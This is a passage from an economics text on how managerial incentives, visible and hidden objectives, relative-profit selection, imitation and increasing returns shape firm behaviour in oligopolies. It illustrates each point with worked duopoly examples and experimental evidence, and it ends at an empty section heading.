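In 1985 John Vickers analyzed managers who maximize profit plus a bonus for each unit produced. A manager with a bonus of b behaves as if the 12 in the formula were 12 + b. When the two managers have bonuses b₁ and b₂ and each knows the other's, firm 1 produces:

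x₁ = (12 + 2b₁ − b₂) / 3

Firm 2's output follows the same formula with the bonuses swapped. The price minus the unit cost is (12 − b₁ − b₂)/3, so firm 1's actual profit is:

(12 + 2b₁ − b₂) × (12 − b₁ − b₂) / 9

We assume that the owner adjusts the manager's basic salary so that the bonus doesn't change total pay. If firm 2 has no bonus, firm 1's profit is highest at b₁ = 3. Firm 1 then produces 6, firm 2 cuts its output to 3, and they earn 18 and 9 respectively. Firm 2 is worse off than if neither firm had a bonus, but it cannot do better while firm 1 produces 6. If it produced 4, it would earn only 8.

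Firm 1 would also produce 6 and earn 18 if it could fix its output before its rival chose. The bonus helps because it makes the high output believable. A profit maximizer that merely announced an output of 6 would prefer to produce 4.5 once its rival had cut back to 3.

Firm 2's owner can use the same method. Firm 1's best bonus is 3 − b₂/4 and firm 2's is 3 − b₁/4, so both settle on 2.4. Each firm then produces 4.8 and earns 11.52. Both owners would be better off without bonuses, but neither gains by dropping the bonus while the other keeps it. The table shows a firm's profit with and without a bonus of 2.4.

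| | Rival has no bonus | Rival has a bonus of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm has no bonus | 16 | 10.24 |
| Firm has a bonus of 2.4 | 17.92 | 11.52 |

Adding a third firm makes the owners' problem worse. Each owner still settles on a bonus of 2.4, but each firm earns 4.32, compared with 9 if all three maximized profit.

Fershtman and Judd (1987), in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, and Sklivas (1987), in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives*, studied the same problem with managers whose pay depends on both profit and sales revenue. Write p for price, c for unit cost, x for output and w for the weight on profit. The manager then maximizes:

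w(p − c)x + (1 − w)px = (p − c)x + (1 − w)cx

A weight on revenue is therefore equivalent to a bonus of (1 − w)c per unit. If each unit costs 6 to make, a weight of 60% on profit and 40% on revenue is equivalent to a bonus of 2.4 per unit. Fershtman and Judd found that owners depart less from profit maximization when they are unsure what costs will be, and more when the two firms' costs tend to move together.

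### Why a small distortion pays

Suppose firm 1's bonus is only 0.1. If firm 2 kept producing 4, the bonus would reduce firm 1's profit by 0.0025, because a small change around the most profitable output hardly affects profit. But firm 2 cuts its output slightly, which raises firm 1's profit to 16.13. When the distortion is small, the gain from the rival's response is much larger than the direct loss.

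Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved in *What to maximize if you must* that this reasoning applies to almost every game in which players choose from a continuous range of actions and know each other's objectives. For almost any way of distorting a player's objective, some amount of the distortion raises the player's true payoff. A selection process that rewards true payoffs therefore cannot settle on a population of pure payoff maximizers. The theorem contradicts Friedman's claim for markets where firms know each other's objectives.

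Growth-seeking isn't profitable in every market. In some, a firm profits instead from an aversion to output. The benefit also disappears if rivals are too numerous to notice one firm. In Luo's model, where only profit maximizers survive, each firm is tiny relative to the market, so an aggressive objective reduces its profit without making rivals cut back.

### When objectives spread by the profit they earn

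Owners might choose aggressive managers after studying the market, but objectives can also spread without anyone choosing them, as in *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel, 2007). In its model, players from a large population meet in random pairs, and each pair plays the equilibrium that follows from its two objectives. Objectives that bring higher true payoffs become more common. Among firms, this could happen because others imitate the decision rules of successful firms, or because successful firms take part in a larger share of the market's business.

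The proof eliminates objectives that always do worse than some alternative. Suppose firms in the duopoly have bonuses between 0 and 6. The best reply to a rival's bonus of b is 3 − b/4, which lies between 1.5 and 3. Against any rival, a firm with a bonus below 1.5 therefore earns less than one with a bonus of 1.5, and a firm with a bonus above 3 earns less than one with a bonus of 3. Once those firms are rare, nearly all rivals have bonuses between 1.5 and 3, so the best replies lie between 2.25 and about 2.63. The range keeps narrowing until only 2.4 is left. Pure profit maximization, which is a bonus of zero, disappears in the first round.

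The surviving bonus is smaller when the firms' products differ. If a rival's extra unit lowers a firm's price by d times as much as an extra unit of its own, the population converges to a bonus of:

12d² / (4 + 2d − d²)

This approaches 2.4 as the products become identical and d approaches 1. At d = 0.5 it is about 0.63. At d = 0 the bonus is zero because the firms do not affect each other.

As the aggressive firms take over, average profit in the duopoly falls by 28%, from 16 to 11.52, even though selection always favors the firms that earn more. In the Price equation, the selection term is positive, but every firm's profit falls as its rivals become more aggressive, and this loss is larger than the gain from selection.

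Heifetz and colleagues interpret the bonus as optimism. A manager who wants to maximize profit but believes that the 12 in the formula is 14.4 makes the same choices as a manager with a bonus of 2.4. Selection by profit could therefore fill an industry with overconfident managers who all describe themselves as profit maximizers.

### Which visible objectives survive

Models in which players can see each other's objectives differ on which objectives survive, mainly because they start with different sets. In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?* (1994, final version 1998), Bester and Güth modeled players who each maximize their own payoff plus a weight, α, times the other player's. They allowed only weights between 0 and 1, so a player could be selfish or altruistic but not spiteful (Alger 2022, *Evolutionarily stable preferences*). Friedel Bolle and Alex Possajennikov later allowed negative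 weights.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya went further in *Evolution of Preferences* (2007) and allowed every possible preference over the outcomes of a game with a finite number of actions. They found that when players can see each other's preferences, a population can be evolutionarily stable only if its behavior is efficient, meaning that it gives the players the highest payoff they could achieve by all acting alike. (A preference is evolutionarily stable if, once common, it cannot be displaced by a rare alternative.)

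The table applies these results to the duopoly.

| Objectives allowed | What can survive | Output of each firm | Profit of each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own profit plus a weight of 0 to 1 on the rival's profit | Pure profit maximization | 4 | 16 |
| The same, but with negative weights allowed | A weight of −1/3 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Own profit plus a bonus per unit | A bonus of 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.52 |
| Any objective | Only objectives that lead to the highest joint profit | 3 | 18 |

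Pure profit maximization survives in the top row only because no firm in that model can be more aggressive than a profit maximizer. With the next two sets of objectives, firms compete to look aggressive, and all of them end up worse off.

The efficient outcome in the bottom row depends on a more flexible kind of newcomer. Suppose every existing firm has a bonus of 2.4, and a few newcomers arrive that have no preference about output. When a newcomer meets an existing firm, both produce 4.8 and earn 11.52, the same as when two existing firms meet. When two newcomers recognize each other, they produce 3 each and earn 18 each. Newcomers therefore earn as much as existing firms do against an existing firm, and more against each other, so they spread. No firm with a fixed bonus can do both, so aggressive firms last in the model of Heifetz and colleagues.

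A population that produces 3 each is also hard to protect. If its firms simply liked producing 3, an ordinary profit maximizer could produce 4.5 against them and earn 20.25. Their objectives must lead them to respond harshly to any firm that visibly wants more, much as a cartel punishes outsiders. A stable population must be efficient, but this does not guarantee that an efficient population is stable or that selection will ever produce one.

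The model with bonuses best fits a growth-seeking firm, because such a firm wants more output from the start and does not decide case by case whether to cooperate. But the result would not last in an industry where flexible firms could find one another and cooperate.

### Price competition favors softer firms

Aggression gives a firm an advantage only if its rivals retreat. When firms compete by setting prices, rivals usually respond to a price cut by cutting their own.

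Suppose two firms sell similar but not identical products. Let p₁ and p₂ be their prices minus unit cost, and let firm 1 sell 12 − 2p₁ + p₂ units, with firm 2's sales given by the same formula with p₁ and p₂ swapped. If both firms maximize profit, they set p₁ = p₂ = 4, and each sells 8 units and earns 32. If firm 1 instead maximizes profit plus a bonus of about 0.54 per unit sold, it sets p₁ = 3.71. Its rival responds by lowering p₂ to 3.93, and firm 1's profit, not counting the bonus, falls to about 31.6.

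Penalizing output works better. If firm 1's manager loses 0.54 for each unit sold, firm 1 sets p₁ = 4.29, the rival raises its own price to 4.07, and firm 1 earns about 32.1. When both owners choose the best penalty, each firm earns about 33.3. Fershtman and Judd found this reversal, as did Sklivas. Sklivas describes the outcome as closer to collusion than ordinary price competition is, while quantity competition with delegation is closer to perfect competition.

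Economists call the outputs in the first duopoly *strategic substitutes* because when one firm produces more, the other prefers to produce less. The prices here are *strategic complements* because when one firm raises its price, the other prefers to raise its own. Bester and Güth found that whether altruism or selfishness succeeds depends on the same distinction.

In the price example, the soft firm's rival earns about 33.2, more than the soft firm does. Softness can still spread, because a soft firm earns more than the 32 that profit maximizers earn when they compete with each other. It could not spread this way if selection depended only on whether a firm earned more than its direct rival.

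Economists usually think the quantity model better describes industries in which firms must commit to capacity or production before they sell. A growth-seeking cement maker that has already built a large plant may deter a rival from building one. A growth-seeking firm whose rivals can match its prices overnight is more likely to start a price war. Aggression raises profit by 12.5% in the quantity duopoly, while softness raises it by less than half a percent in the price duopoly, so selection for softness could be very slow.

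### Hidden objectives

An aggressive objective does not help a firm if rivals cannot see it. Suppose every firm in the quantity duopoly maximizes profit, and one secretly adopts a bonus of 3. Its rival still produces 4. The firm produces 5.5 and earns 13.75, less than the 16 it would have earned by maximizing profit.

Hidden profit maximizers can also take over a market of aggressive firms. If everyone has a bonus of 2.4 and nobody can observe objectives, a new profit maximizer produces 3.6 against its rival's 4.8. It earns 12.96, compared with the 11.52 that aggressive firms earn against each other. If the rival had known the newcomer's objective, it would have produced 5.6, and the newcomer would have earned only 10.24. Alger describes the general result that players who maximize their own payoff prevail when players cannot observe each other's preferences.

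An owner can undermine strategic delegation by announcing one contract and privately agreeing to another. In 1991, Michael Katz examined contracts that rivals cannot observe. In the duopoly, suppose the rival sees a bonus of 3 and cuts its output to 3. The owner can now secretly ask the manager to produce 4.5 instead of 6, which raises profit from 18 to 20.25. The manager loses 4.5 in bonuses, but the owner saves that amount, so the owner can compensate the manager and still keep the extra 2.25 of profit. A rival that expects this will ignore the announced contract and produce 4.

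The objection is much weaker if the manager really wants a large firm. Suppose each extra unit of output is worth 3 to the manager personally, even without a bonus. Cutting output by 1.5 units would then reduce the manager's satisfaction by 4.5. The extra profit of 2.25 could not compensate for that loss, so the owners and the manager would have no private deal to make. A founder who runs the firm and is known for wanting to expand may therefore be more convincing to rivals than a hired manager with a sales bonus. The owners could replace a hired manager who loved growth, but rivals would probably notice.

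Rivals may also learn from what a firm does. Heifetz and colleagues point out that players in their model who only respond to each other's previous action end up at the same equilibrium as players who know each other's objectives. In the duopoly, a firm with a bonus of 3 would produce 5.5 in the first year and earn 13.75. If its rival responded the next year by cutting its output to 3.25, the firm would earn about 17.9. The two firms' outputs would then move toward 6 and 3.

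When rivals can learn from a firm's past output, secret contracts are less of a problem, but a patient profit maximizer could also produce 6 for several years to teach its rival to produce less. The growth-seeking firm still has an advantage because it will keep producing 6 even when cutting back would be more profitable, so its rival has less reason to wait for it to change course.

### Partly visible objectives

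Real firms' objectives are only partly visible. Public pay disclosures reveal some of a manager's incentives, and outsiders might be able to inspect the objective of an AI system running a firm, but a private promise may leave no evidence.

In *What to maximize if you must*, Heifetz and colleagues examined a duopoly in which each firm receives an imperfect signal of the other's objective. If the signal's error has an upper limit, the population still does not converge to profit maximization. The limit matters because a firm that receives an extreme enough signal can then be certain that its rival is not a profit maximizer. Under further assumptions, the population converges to the same bonus as it would if firms observed each other's objectives perfectly.

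They report similar results if firms see each other's objectives in some encounters and not in others. Suppose this happens with probability q in the duopoly. An aggressive firm gains from its rival's retreat when its objective is visible and loses from overproduction when it is hidden. Balancing the two gives a surviving bonus of:

24q / (9 + q)

If objectives are visible half the time, the bonus is about 1.26. If they are visible one time in ten, it is about 0.26. Limited visibility therefore supports only a little aggression.

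Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya also found that a behavior from which no player would want to deviate may still be unstable if players learn each other's preferences with certainty, even very rarely. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that such behavior is stable when the signals players receive about those preferences are almost uninformative, however often they receive them. A rival that rarely learns a firm's true objective could therefore affect selection more than one that constantly hears vague rumors about it.

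In Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's framework, there may be no stable population when players can see each other's objectives only some of the time. Selection favors efficient behavior when objectives are visible and players who maximize their own payoff when they are hidden. These pressures conflict in the duopoly, because when both firms produce the efficient output of 3, either can earn more by producing 4.5.

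### Evidence from experiments and executive pay

Laboratory evidence is mixed on whether owners choose aggressive managers. In *Strategic delegation in experimental markets*, Huck, Müller and Normann (2004) had participants play the owners and managers of two firms that competed by choosing how much to produce. Owners could pay managers for profit alone or add a sales bonus. Theory predicted that owners would add the bonus, but they rarely did.

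Huck and colleagues concluded that the owners were right, because managers did not behave as the theory predicted when only one of them had a bonus. The theory is sensitive to such departures. In the duopoly above, a bonus of 3 is profitable only if the rival cuts its output from 4 to below about 3.46, which is about half of the predicted cut. If the rival cuts less, the owner would have done better with a profit-maximizing manager. People who resent giving way to an aggressive competitor could easily cut less than that, which would protect them from further aggression.

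Potters and Yang (2019) report in *Delegation with complements and substitutes* that a 2016 experiment by Iván Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues gave more support to the theory. Owners in the experiment made their managers more aggressive by paying them less when competitors earned more. This supports the idea that owners use incentives to commit to aggression, but the contracts did not reward managers for their own firm's size.

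Evidence from actual companies is harder to interpret. Studies typically find that executive pay depends only weakly on the firm's performance. Owners might write such contracts to commit their managers to something other than profit or to protect them from bad luck, and researchers cannot infer the motive from pay figures alone.

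## Harming rivals more than oneself

A visible preference for output raises a firm's profit only if its rivals respond by producing less. In a market with few firms, however, overproduction can succeed even against a rival that never reacts, if success means doing better than the other firms. Overproduction can reduce rivals' profits more than the firm's own, just as a runner in Alchian's race can win by slowing the others down more than himself.

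In *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, Schaffer (1989) used this possibility to dispute Friedman's claim that profit maximization sums up the conditions for survival. A firm with market power, whose output affects the price, can give up some profit to reduce its rivals' profits by more. It is then less likely to survive than if it had maximized profit, but more likely to survive than its competitors. This does not require rivals to know the firm's objective or the firm to commit to anything.

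Biologists call this behavior spite, which *Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) defines as the willingness to harm oneself in order to harm another more. A manager who simply wants a bigger factory does the same damage without any ill will.

### A smaller profit and a lead

In the earlier quantity duopoly, price minus unit cost is 12 minus total output, and two profit maximizers each produce 4 and earn 16. If firm 1 raises its output to 6 while firm 2 keeps producing 4, the margin on each unit falls from 4 to 2, so firm 1 earns 12 and firm 2 earns 8. Firm 1 therefore reduces its own profit by 4 and its rival's by 8.

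If both firms produce 6, the price equals unit cost and neither earns a profit. If firm 2 then cut its output to 4, it would earn 8, but firm 1 would earn 12 without changing its output. An owner who wanted income would still make the cut. But if the market keeps only the firm that earns more, that owner's firm would be driven out.

*Relative profit* is a firm's profit minus that of its rivals. For firm 1 it is:

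(12 − x₁ − x₂) × (x₁ − x₂) = (12x₁ − x₁²) − (12x₂ − x₂²)

Firm 1's output appears only in the first bracket on the right, which is highest at x₁ = 6 whatever firm 2 does. The firm whose output is closer to 6 therefore always has the higher profit. Against a profit maximizer that produces 4, a firm earns more than its rival with any output between 4 and 8. Above 8 it does worse than its rival, because the price is then below cost and the larger firm loses more. So this kind of selection rewards considerable overproduction, but not unlimited expansion.

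A profit maximizer that adapts to its rival falls even further behind. When firm 1 produces 6, the profit maximizer earns the most by producing 3, which raises its own profit from 8 to 9 but raises firm 1's from 12 to 18.

When firms compete by setting prices, strategic delegation favors managers who price less aggressively, but selection on relative profit still favors aggressive pricing. In the earlier price example, two profit maximizers set their prices 4 above unit cost and earn 32 each. If one cuts its margin to 3 and the other does not respond, the firm that cut its price earns 30 and its rival earns 28.

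### Which firms count as rivals

Suppose there are 1,000 duopolies and a single firm in one of them produces 6 units. It earns 12 and its rival earns 8, but the 1,998 firms in the other markets earn 16 each. If firms copy the most profitable firms in the whole economy, none will copy this one.

Morgan and Steiglitz point out that the standard replicator dynamic in biology rules out spite because it measures how well each type of behavior does across the entire population. They propose a version in which selection works on local outcomes. Metcalfe's equation for market shares is already local, since it compares firms that sell in the same market. If the two firms in the duopoly have capital of 100 each and reinvest all their profit, the overproducer grows by 12% and its rival by 8%. The overproducer gains share even though both firms would have grown by 16% if it had produced less.

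Schaffer's argument differs in the same way from the models of visible objectives, where firms compete in pairs but spread according to what they earn across the population. In those models, the surviving objective put a weight of −1/3 on the rival's profit, whereas a firm that maximizes relative profit puts a weight of −1 on it.

### Copying the leader

This kind of selection can work without any firm failing. *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Vega-Redondo, 1997) models firms with identical costs that copy the output of whichever firm earned the most in the previous period. Occasionally a firm experiments with some other output. If experiments are rare, the market is almost always at the output where price equals cost. Economists call this the competitive or Walrasian outcome and usually expect it only when every firm is too small to affect the price.

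The duopoly shows why the process runs in one direction. Suppose 4 and 6 are the only possible outputs and each firm has a 1% chance of experimenting in any period. If both firms produce 4 and one tries 6, it earns 12 while the other earns 8, so the other firm copies it. If both produce 6 and one tries 4, it earns 8 while the other earns 12, so it goes back to 6. Leaving the competitive outcome, where both produce 6, therefore takes two experiments in the same period. On average, the firms move from both producing 4 to both producing 6 after about 50 periods, and they take about 10,000 periods to move back.

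*The Evolutionary Logic of Feeling Small* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2002) explains why the result holds for any number of firms. By definition, the competitive output is the most profitable one at the competitive price. If some firms produce less, the price rises, which favors firms with more to sell. If some produce more, the price falls, which favors firms with less to sell. Either way, a firm at the competitive output earns more than the firms that depart from it, however many do.

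The assumption of identical costs matters. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) proved that with even the slightest difference in costs, the market will spend some of its time at every outcome in which all firms produce the same amount. A firm with lower costs can earn the most even when it cuts output, so its rivals copy its cuts as well as its increases. Suppose both firms in the duopoly produce 6 and firm 1's unit cost is lower by 0.5. If firm 1 tries an output of 5, it earns 7.5 while firm 2 earns 6, so firm 2 also cuts its output to 5. Yet when Apesteguia and colleagues ran such markets in the laboratory, the competitive outcome still predicted behavior well.

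### Do people copy the most successful firm?

*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997) tested the theory with 120 participants in Berlin. A Cournot oligopoly is a market in which a few firms choose quantities, as in the duopoly above. Each market had four sellers and ran for 40 rounds. The price was 100 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. Total output would be 79.2 if each seller maximized its profit given the others' output, and 99 at the competitive outcome. The researchers varied what the participants knew.

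| Knowledge of demand and costs | Information about rivals | Average total output, last 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Their combined output | 82.6 |
| Full | Each one's output and profit | 91.6 |
| Only that conditions are constant and equal for all, and that more output lowers the price | Each one's output and profit | 96.4 |
| None | Each one's output and profit | 138.9 |
| None | None | 93.6 |

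The first two rows give the clearest evidence. Participants who understood the market produced about 9 units more when they could see how much each rival made and earned. The other rows are harder to interpret. People who had no information about their rivals could not have copied them, yet they also ended up near the competitive output, probably because they had started with very high quantities and were slowly cutting back. Those who produced 138.9 units lost money in almost every round, and the researchers suspected that these participants had not understood the situation.

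Even with full information, only six of the 24 participants in the second row copied the leader, moving noticeably toward the output of the most profitable firm. Another 16 moved noticeably toward their own most profitable output.

*Imitation* (Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler, 2003) tested whether it matters whom firms copy, using 162 participants in three-firm markets over 60 rounds. Participants chose among five output levels from 20 to 40 without knowing how output affected profits, and they met new rivals every round. The profit-maximizing outcome was 30 per firm and the competitive one was 40. Average output was 32.96 when participants saw only the rivals in their own market, 30.32 when they saw only people in the same position in other markets, and 31.71 when they saw both. The theory predicts this ranking because a firm that overproduces looks successful compared with the rivals it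 harms, but unsuccessful compared with firms in other markets.

The effect was much smaller than pure imitation would cause. In simulations where firms copied the best performer 80% of the time and otherwise chose at random, firms that saw their own rivals produced 37.7. The participants' output was only about a third of the way from 30 to 40, even in the last 30 rounds. Bosch-Domènech and Vriend (1999) ran a similar experiment and found the players "rather reluctant to imitate."

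Imitation may also wear off. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2012), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, shortened each round to four seconds so that they could run 1,200 of them. Participants saw everyone's output and profit but were not told how profits arose. Within 50 rounds, price had fallen close to cost, as in earlier experiments. Output soon began to drop, and it eventually fell below the level expected if each firm maximized its own profit. Pairs ended up close to full collusion, and groups of three often came much closer to it than they had been. The participants never learned their most profitable reply to a given output. They matched one another's quantities and reversed any change that had reduced their own profit, and together these habits made restraint profitable.

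This is serious evidence against imitation as a permanent force in a market where the same few firms keep competing. It is less relevant to selection through failure, because nobody in the experiment had to leave the market for falling behind. Managers who love growth for its own sake would also have less reason to learn restraint than participants who were there to earn money.

### When the advantage disappears

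In a market with many firms, the profit-maximizing output is already close to the competitive one. If n firms face the demand in the duopoly example, profit maximizers produce 12/(n + 1) each, and the competitive output is 12/n each. The competitive output is 50% higher with two firms, 10% higher with ten and 1% higher with a hundred. One firm among a hundred profit maximizers can still earn more than its rivals by producing more than each of them, up to twice as much. But once every firm produces the competitive output, total output is only 1% higher than under profit maximization, so selection on relative profit hardly changes the outcome.

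The advantage disappears when firms do not affect one another's profits. In the earlier example of differing products, d runs from 0 (the firms do not affect each other) to 1 (the products are identical). The output that maximizes relative profit is 6 for every d, but the profit-maximizing output rises toward 6 as d falls to 0.

| d | Output when both maximize profit | Profit of each | Output when both maximize relative profit | Profit of each |
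|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 23.04 | 6 | 18 |
| 0 | 6 | 36 | 6 | 36 |

When d = 0, each firm is alone in its own market and cannot hurt the others, so the best way to get ahead is to maximize profit.

Someone must also finance any losses. Zero profit is sustainable if unit cost already includes a normal return on capital, but many firms have fixed costs on top. Suppose each firm in the original duopoly has fixed costs of 10 a year. Two profit maximizers then each earn 6 after fixed costs. If firm 1 expands its output to 6, it still earns 2, while firm 2 loses 2. Firm 2's most profitable reply only reduces its loss to 1. Spite is most effective in this case because the overproducer can cover its costs from its own earnings, while the profit maximizer cannot.

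If firm 2 fights back by producing 6 as well, both lose 10 a year, and the firm with more cash or more patient backers wins. The laboratory markets left out this danger, because Huck and colleagues paid each participant a fixed 150 units of experimental money every round so that nobody could end up with a loss. This subsidy was substantial, since profit was about 392 a round at the profit-maximizing outcome and zero at the competitive one.

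### Who gains

Customers benefit from this rivalry while it lasts. Economists measure the benefit as the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they do pay. In the duopoly, this equals half the square of total output, so it rises from 32 when each firm produces 4 to 72 when each produces 6. The increase of 40 is larger than the 32 that the firms lose.

Buyers can end up worse off if one firm closes. A lone survivor that maximized profit would produce 6, and buyers' gain would fall to 18, less than when two profit maximizers shared the market. A growth-seeking survivor would produce more than 6, but probably less than two firms competing to get ahead.

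Alós-Ferrer and Ania apply the same reasoning to people who share a common resource. They find that selection on relative success makes overuse even worse than ordinary self-interest does, and nobody benefits because there are no customers.

Regulators have often allowed trade associations to publish only industry totals, for fear that detailed figures help firms collude. Huck and colleagues suggested that publishing the details would be better, because their participants competed harder when they saw each rival's output and profit. But the participants who colluded in the 1,200-round experiment had the same details, so the advice may hold only until firms learn that copying the leader lowers their profits.

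## Increasing returns and the reward for early expansion

Most of the models so far assume that a firm's size has no effect on its unit costs or on the appeal of its product. Under *increasing returns*, a firm that is larger, or has produced more, has lower unit costs or a more valuable product. Expansion that loses money at first can pay for itself later, and a brief lead can become permanent. These conditions suit growth-seeking firms, but a profit maximizer that plans ahead would also expand early.

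### How growth can pay for itself

Workers and engineers find cheaper methods as they gain experience, so unit cost often falls with *cumulative output*, the total number of units a firm has ever made. In 1981 Michael Spence showed that this learning rewards a firm for expanding before its rivals, particularly if they cannot copy what it learns. In 1994 Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan found conditions under which the leading firm tends to extend its lead.

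Growth can also make a product more attractive. Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro analyzed such *network effects* in 1985. A messaging service is more useful when more people have it, so buyers try to guess which service will become popular. If many buyers expect the same service to become popular, they can make it so by choosing it.

Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer surveyed network effects together with *switching costs* in 2007. If changing suppliers costs a customer $30 in time and trouble, the current supplier can charge up to $30 more than an equally good rival. Firms that expect this compete hard for new customers, often with low introductory prices.

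Finally, a large firm can spread the cost of research over more output. Steven Klepper built this effect into a 1996 model of how industries come to have a few dominant firms. A process that saves 10 cents a unit is worth $10,000 a year to a firm that makes 100,000 units, but only $1,000 to a firm that makes 10,000. If the research costs $5,000 a year, only the larger firm will pay for it, and its cost advantage will grow.

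### When early losses are worth bearing

Suppose a firm's unit cost starts at $10 and falls by 20% each time its cumulative output doubles. After n doublings, the cost is:

10 × 0.8ⁿ

After six years, a firm that doubles its cumulative output every year has a unit cost of $2.62, compared with $5.12 for a firm that doubles it every two years. The faster firm needs a rapidly growing number of customers, because its yearly output must also double every year.

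If the faster firm then sells 100,000 units a year, its cost advantage of $2.50 per unit is worth $250,000 a year. At an 8% cost of capital, ten years of this advantage are worth about $1.06 million at the start of the race. The firm should therefore be willing to give up as much as that in early profit, compared with growing slowly. If the advantage lasts only three years, the limit falls to about $406,000. If investors require a 20% annual return, even ten years of advantage justify giving up only $351,000.

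The advantage may not last, because a rival can catch up by producing more. Suppose that in the seventh year both firms make as many units as the faster firm made in the sixth. The faster firm's cost falls to $2.30 and the slower firm's to $3.05, so the gap shrinks from $2.50 to $0.75. An early lead in learning is secure only if the leader keeps outselling its rivals or they cannot afford to catch up.

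### Far-sighted profit maximizers and growth-seekers

A firm on a learning curve can maximize profit and still sell below its current unit cost. One more unit today costs $10 to make, but it also moves every later unit one step down the curve. The firm's total cost therefore rises only by the cost of one more unit at the end of the curve, which for the faster firm is $2.62 after six years. Because the savings come later, they are worth less today, which raises the true cost of the extra unit to about $3.79 at a cost of capital of 8% and about $4.98 at 20%.

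A far-sighted profit maximizer therefore expands until an extra unit adds only $3.79 to revenue, while a growth-seeking firm expands further. Suppose the first-year price in dollars is 16 minus the number of units sold in thousands, and every unit brings the same $6.21 in later savings. The table gives the totals in thousands of dollars.

| First-year policy | Units sold (thousands) | Price | First-year profit | Profit plus later savings |
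|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizes this year's profit | 3 | $13.00 | 9 | 27.6 |
| Maximizes long-run profit | 6.1 | $9.90 | −0.6 | 37.3 |
| Seeks growth | 8 | $8.00 | −16 | 33.7 |
| Seeks growth at almost any price | 10 | $6.00 | −40 | 22.1 |

The far-sighted profit maximizer produces twice as much as the short-sighted one and makes a small loss. If it later dominates the market, its early expansion will not be evidence that competition favored growth-seeking firms. An outsider who saw only the first-year accounts would find it hard to tell whether the firm was seeking profit or growth. The difference becomes clearer once costs stop falling, because a profit maximizer then has no reason to sell below cost.

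The moderate growth-seeker expands too much, but it still earns more in the long run than the firm that maximizes this year's profit. If every profit maximizer in a market is short-sighted, growth-seeking firms can therefore become both larger and more profitable over the long run. A far-sighted rival earns more than they do, although they may still end up with more customers.

### How a small lead becomes permanent

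The economist W. Brian Arthur argued in a 1989 article that chance can decide which of two technologies takes over a market. He had already worked through the model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983). Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each permanently chooses technology A or B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone gets more value from a technology that more people have already adopted.

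Suppose the first group would pay $9.50 more for A than for B if nobody had adopted either, and the second group would pay $4.50 more for B. Each adopter adds $1 to a technology's value for later buyers. At first, everyone buys the technology their group prefers, so A's lead rises or falls by one with each buyer, with equal odds.

Once A leads by five, its extra adopters are worth $5 to a later buyer. This outweighs the second group's $4.50 preference for B, so everyone chooses A from then on. Likewise, everyone chooses B once it leads by ten. Arthur calls this *lock-in*.

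To find the chance p that A wins, note that a fair coin toss leaves A's expected lead at zero. The market must eventually end with A ahead by five or B ahead by ten, so:

5p − 10(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 2/3. Lock-in takes 50 buyers on average. An observer who knew every buyer's preferences but not their order of arrival could not predict the winner.

Nobody owns or prices the technologies in Arthur's model, but an owner could gain from early expansion. If A's owner gave away enough copies to start with a lead of two, A's chance of winning would rise from 67% to 80%. Reversing the result later would be much more expensive for B's owner. Fifty buyers after lock-in, A leads by 55, and B's owner would have to cut B's price by more than $50.50 to attract even a buyer who naturally prefers B.

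The winner may also be the worse technology in the long run. Suppose all buyers are alike. Technology A is worth $10 at first and gains $1 with each adopter, while technology B starts at $9 and gains $2. The first buyer chooses A, and so does everyone else. After ten adoptions A is worth $20, but B would have been worth $29 with the same number of adopters.

Lock-in depends on the benefits of adoption continuing to grow. If they level off, Arthur notes, both technologies can survive.

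### Selection when size lowers cost

Metcalfe studied how different kinds of increasing returns affect selection. In the basic version of his equation, the firm with the lowest cost always takes over if all firms have the same propensity to expand. If cost depends on size, the firm that would have lower costs at equal size can lose.

Let firm i's unit cost be:

cᵢ = aᵢ − h × sᵢ

Here sᵢ is its market share, as a number between 0 and 1, and h is the amount by which cost would fall if its share rose from zero to the whole market. Suppose there are two firms, with a₁ = 6, a₂ = 7 and h = 4. At equal size, firm 1 makes each unit for $1 less. But if firm 1 has only 30% of the market, its cost is $4.80 and firm 2's is $4.20, so firm 2 grows faster and its advantage increases. Firm 1 gains share only if its current share is above:

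1/2 − (a₂ − a₁) / 2h

With these numbers, the tipping point is 37.5%. If firm 1 starts below it, firm 2 takes the whole market and makes each unit for $3, although firm 1 could have made it for $2. The higher-cost firm can win only when h is larger than the underlying difference in cost. If h were less than 1, firm 1 would win from any starting share.

Average cost falls even as selection removes the better firm. At the 30% starting point, with k = 0.01, it falls by about 0.28 cents a year. Fisher's principle alone would account for only 0.08 cents of this, and the rest comes from the larger firm's growing scale. An economist who saw costs falling would have no reason to suspect that the worse firm was winning.

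A firm needs to seek growth only until it passes the tipping point. Suppose the price stays at $8 and firm 1 turns each dollar of margin into 1.5 percentage points of growth, compared with one point for firm 2. Starting from a 30% share, firm 1 reaches 37.5% after about 25 years. It can then adopt its rival's reinvestment policy and still win. When costs did not depend on size, a firm that gained share only because it reinvested more had to keep reinvesting more. Reinvesting more early on could also help a firm with inherently higher costs, so the firm that wins the market this way may be either the better or the worse producer.

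Size does not always speed up improvement. Cantner and Vannuccini (2016), in *Innovation and Lock-in*, study versions of the replicator equation in which a technology's quality changes with its market share. Selection moves faster toward a single winner if market leaders improve faster than followers, but if they improve more slowly, the lead can change hands repeatedly and the market can remain shared. Mazzucato also found that market shares become unstable when size slows cost reduction.

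### When rivals race for size

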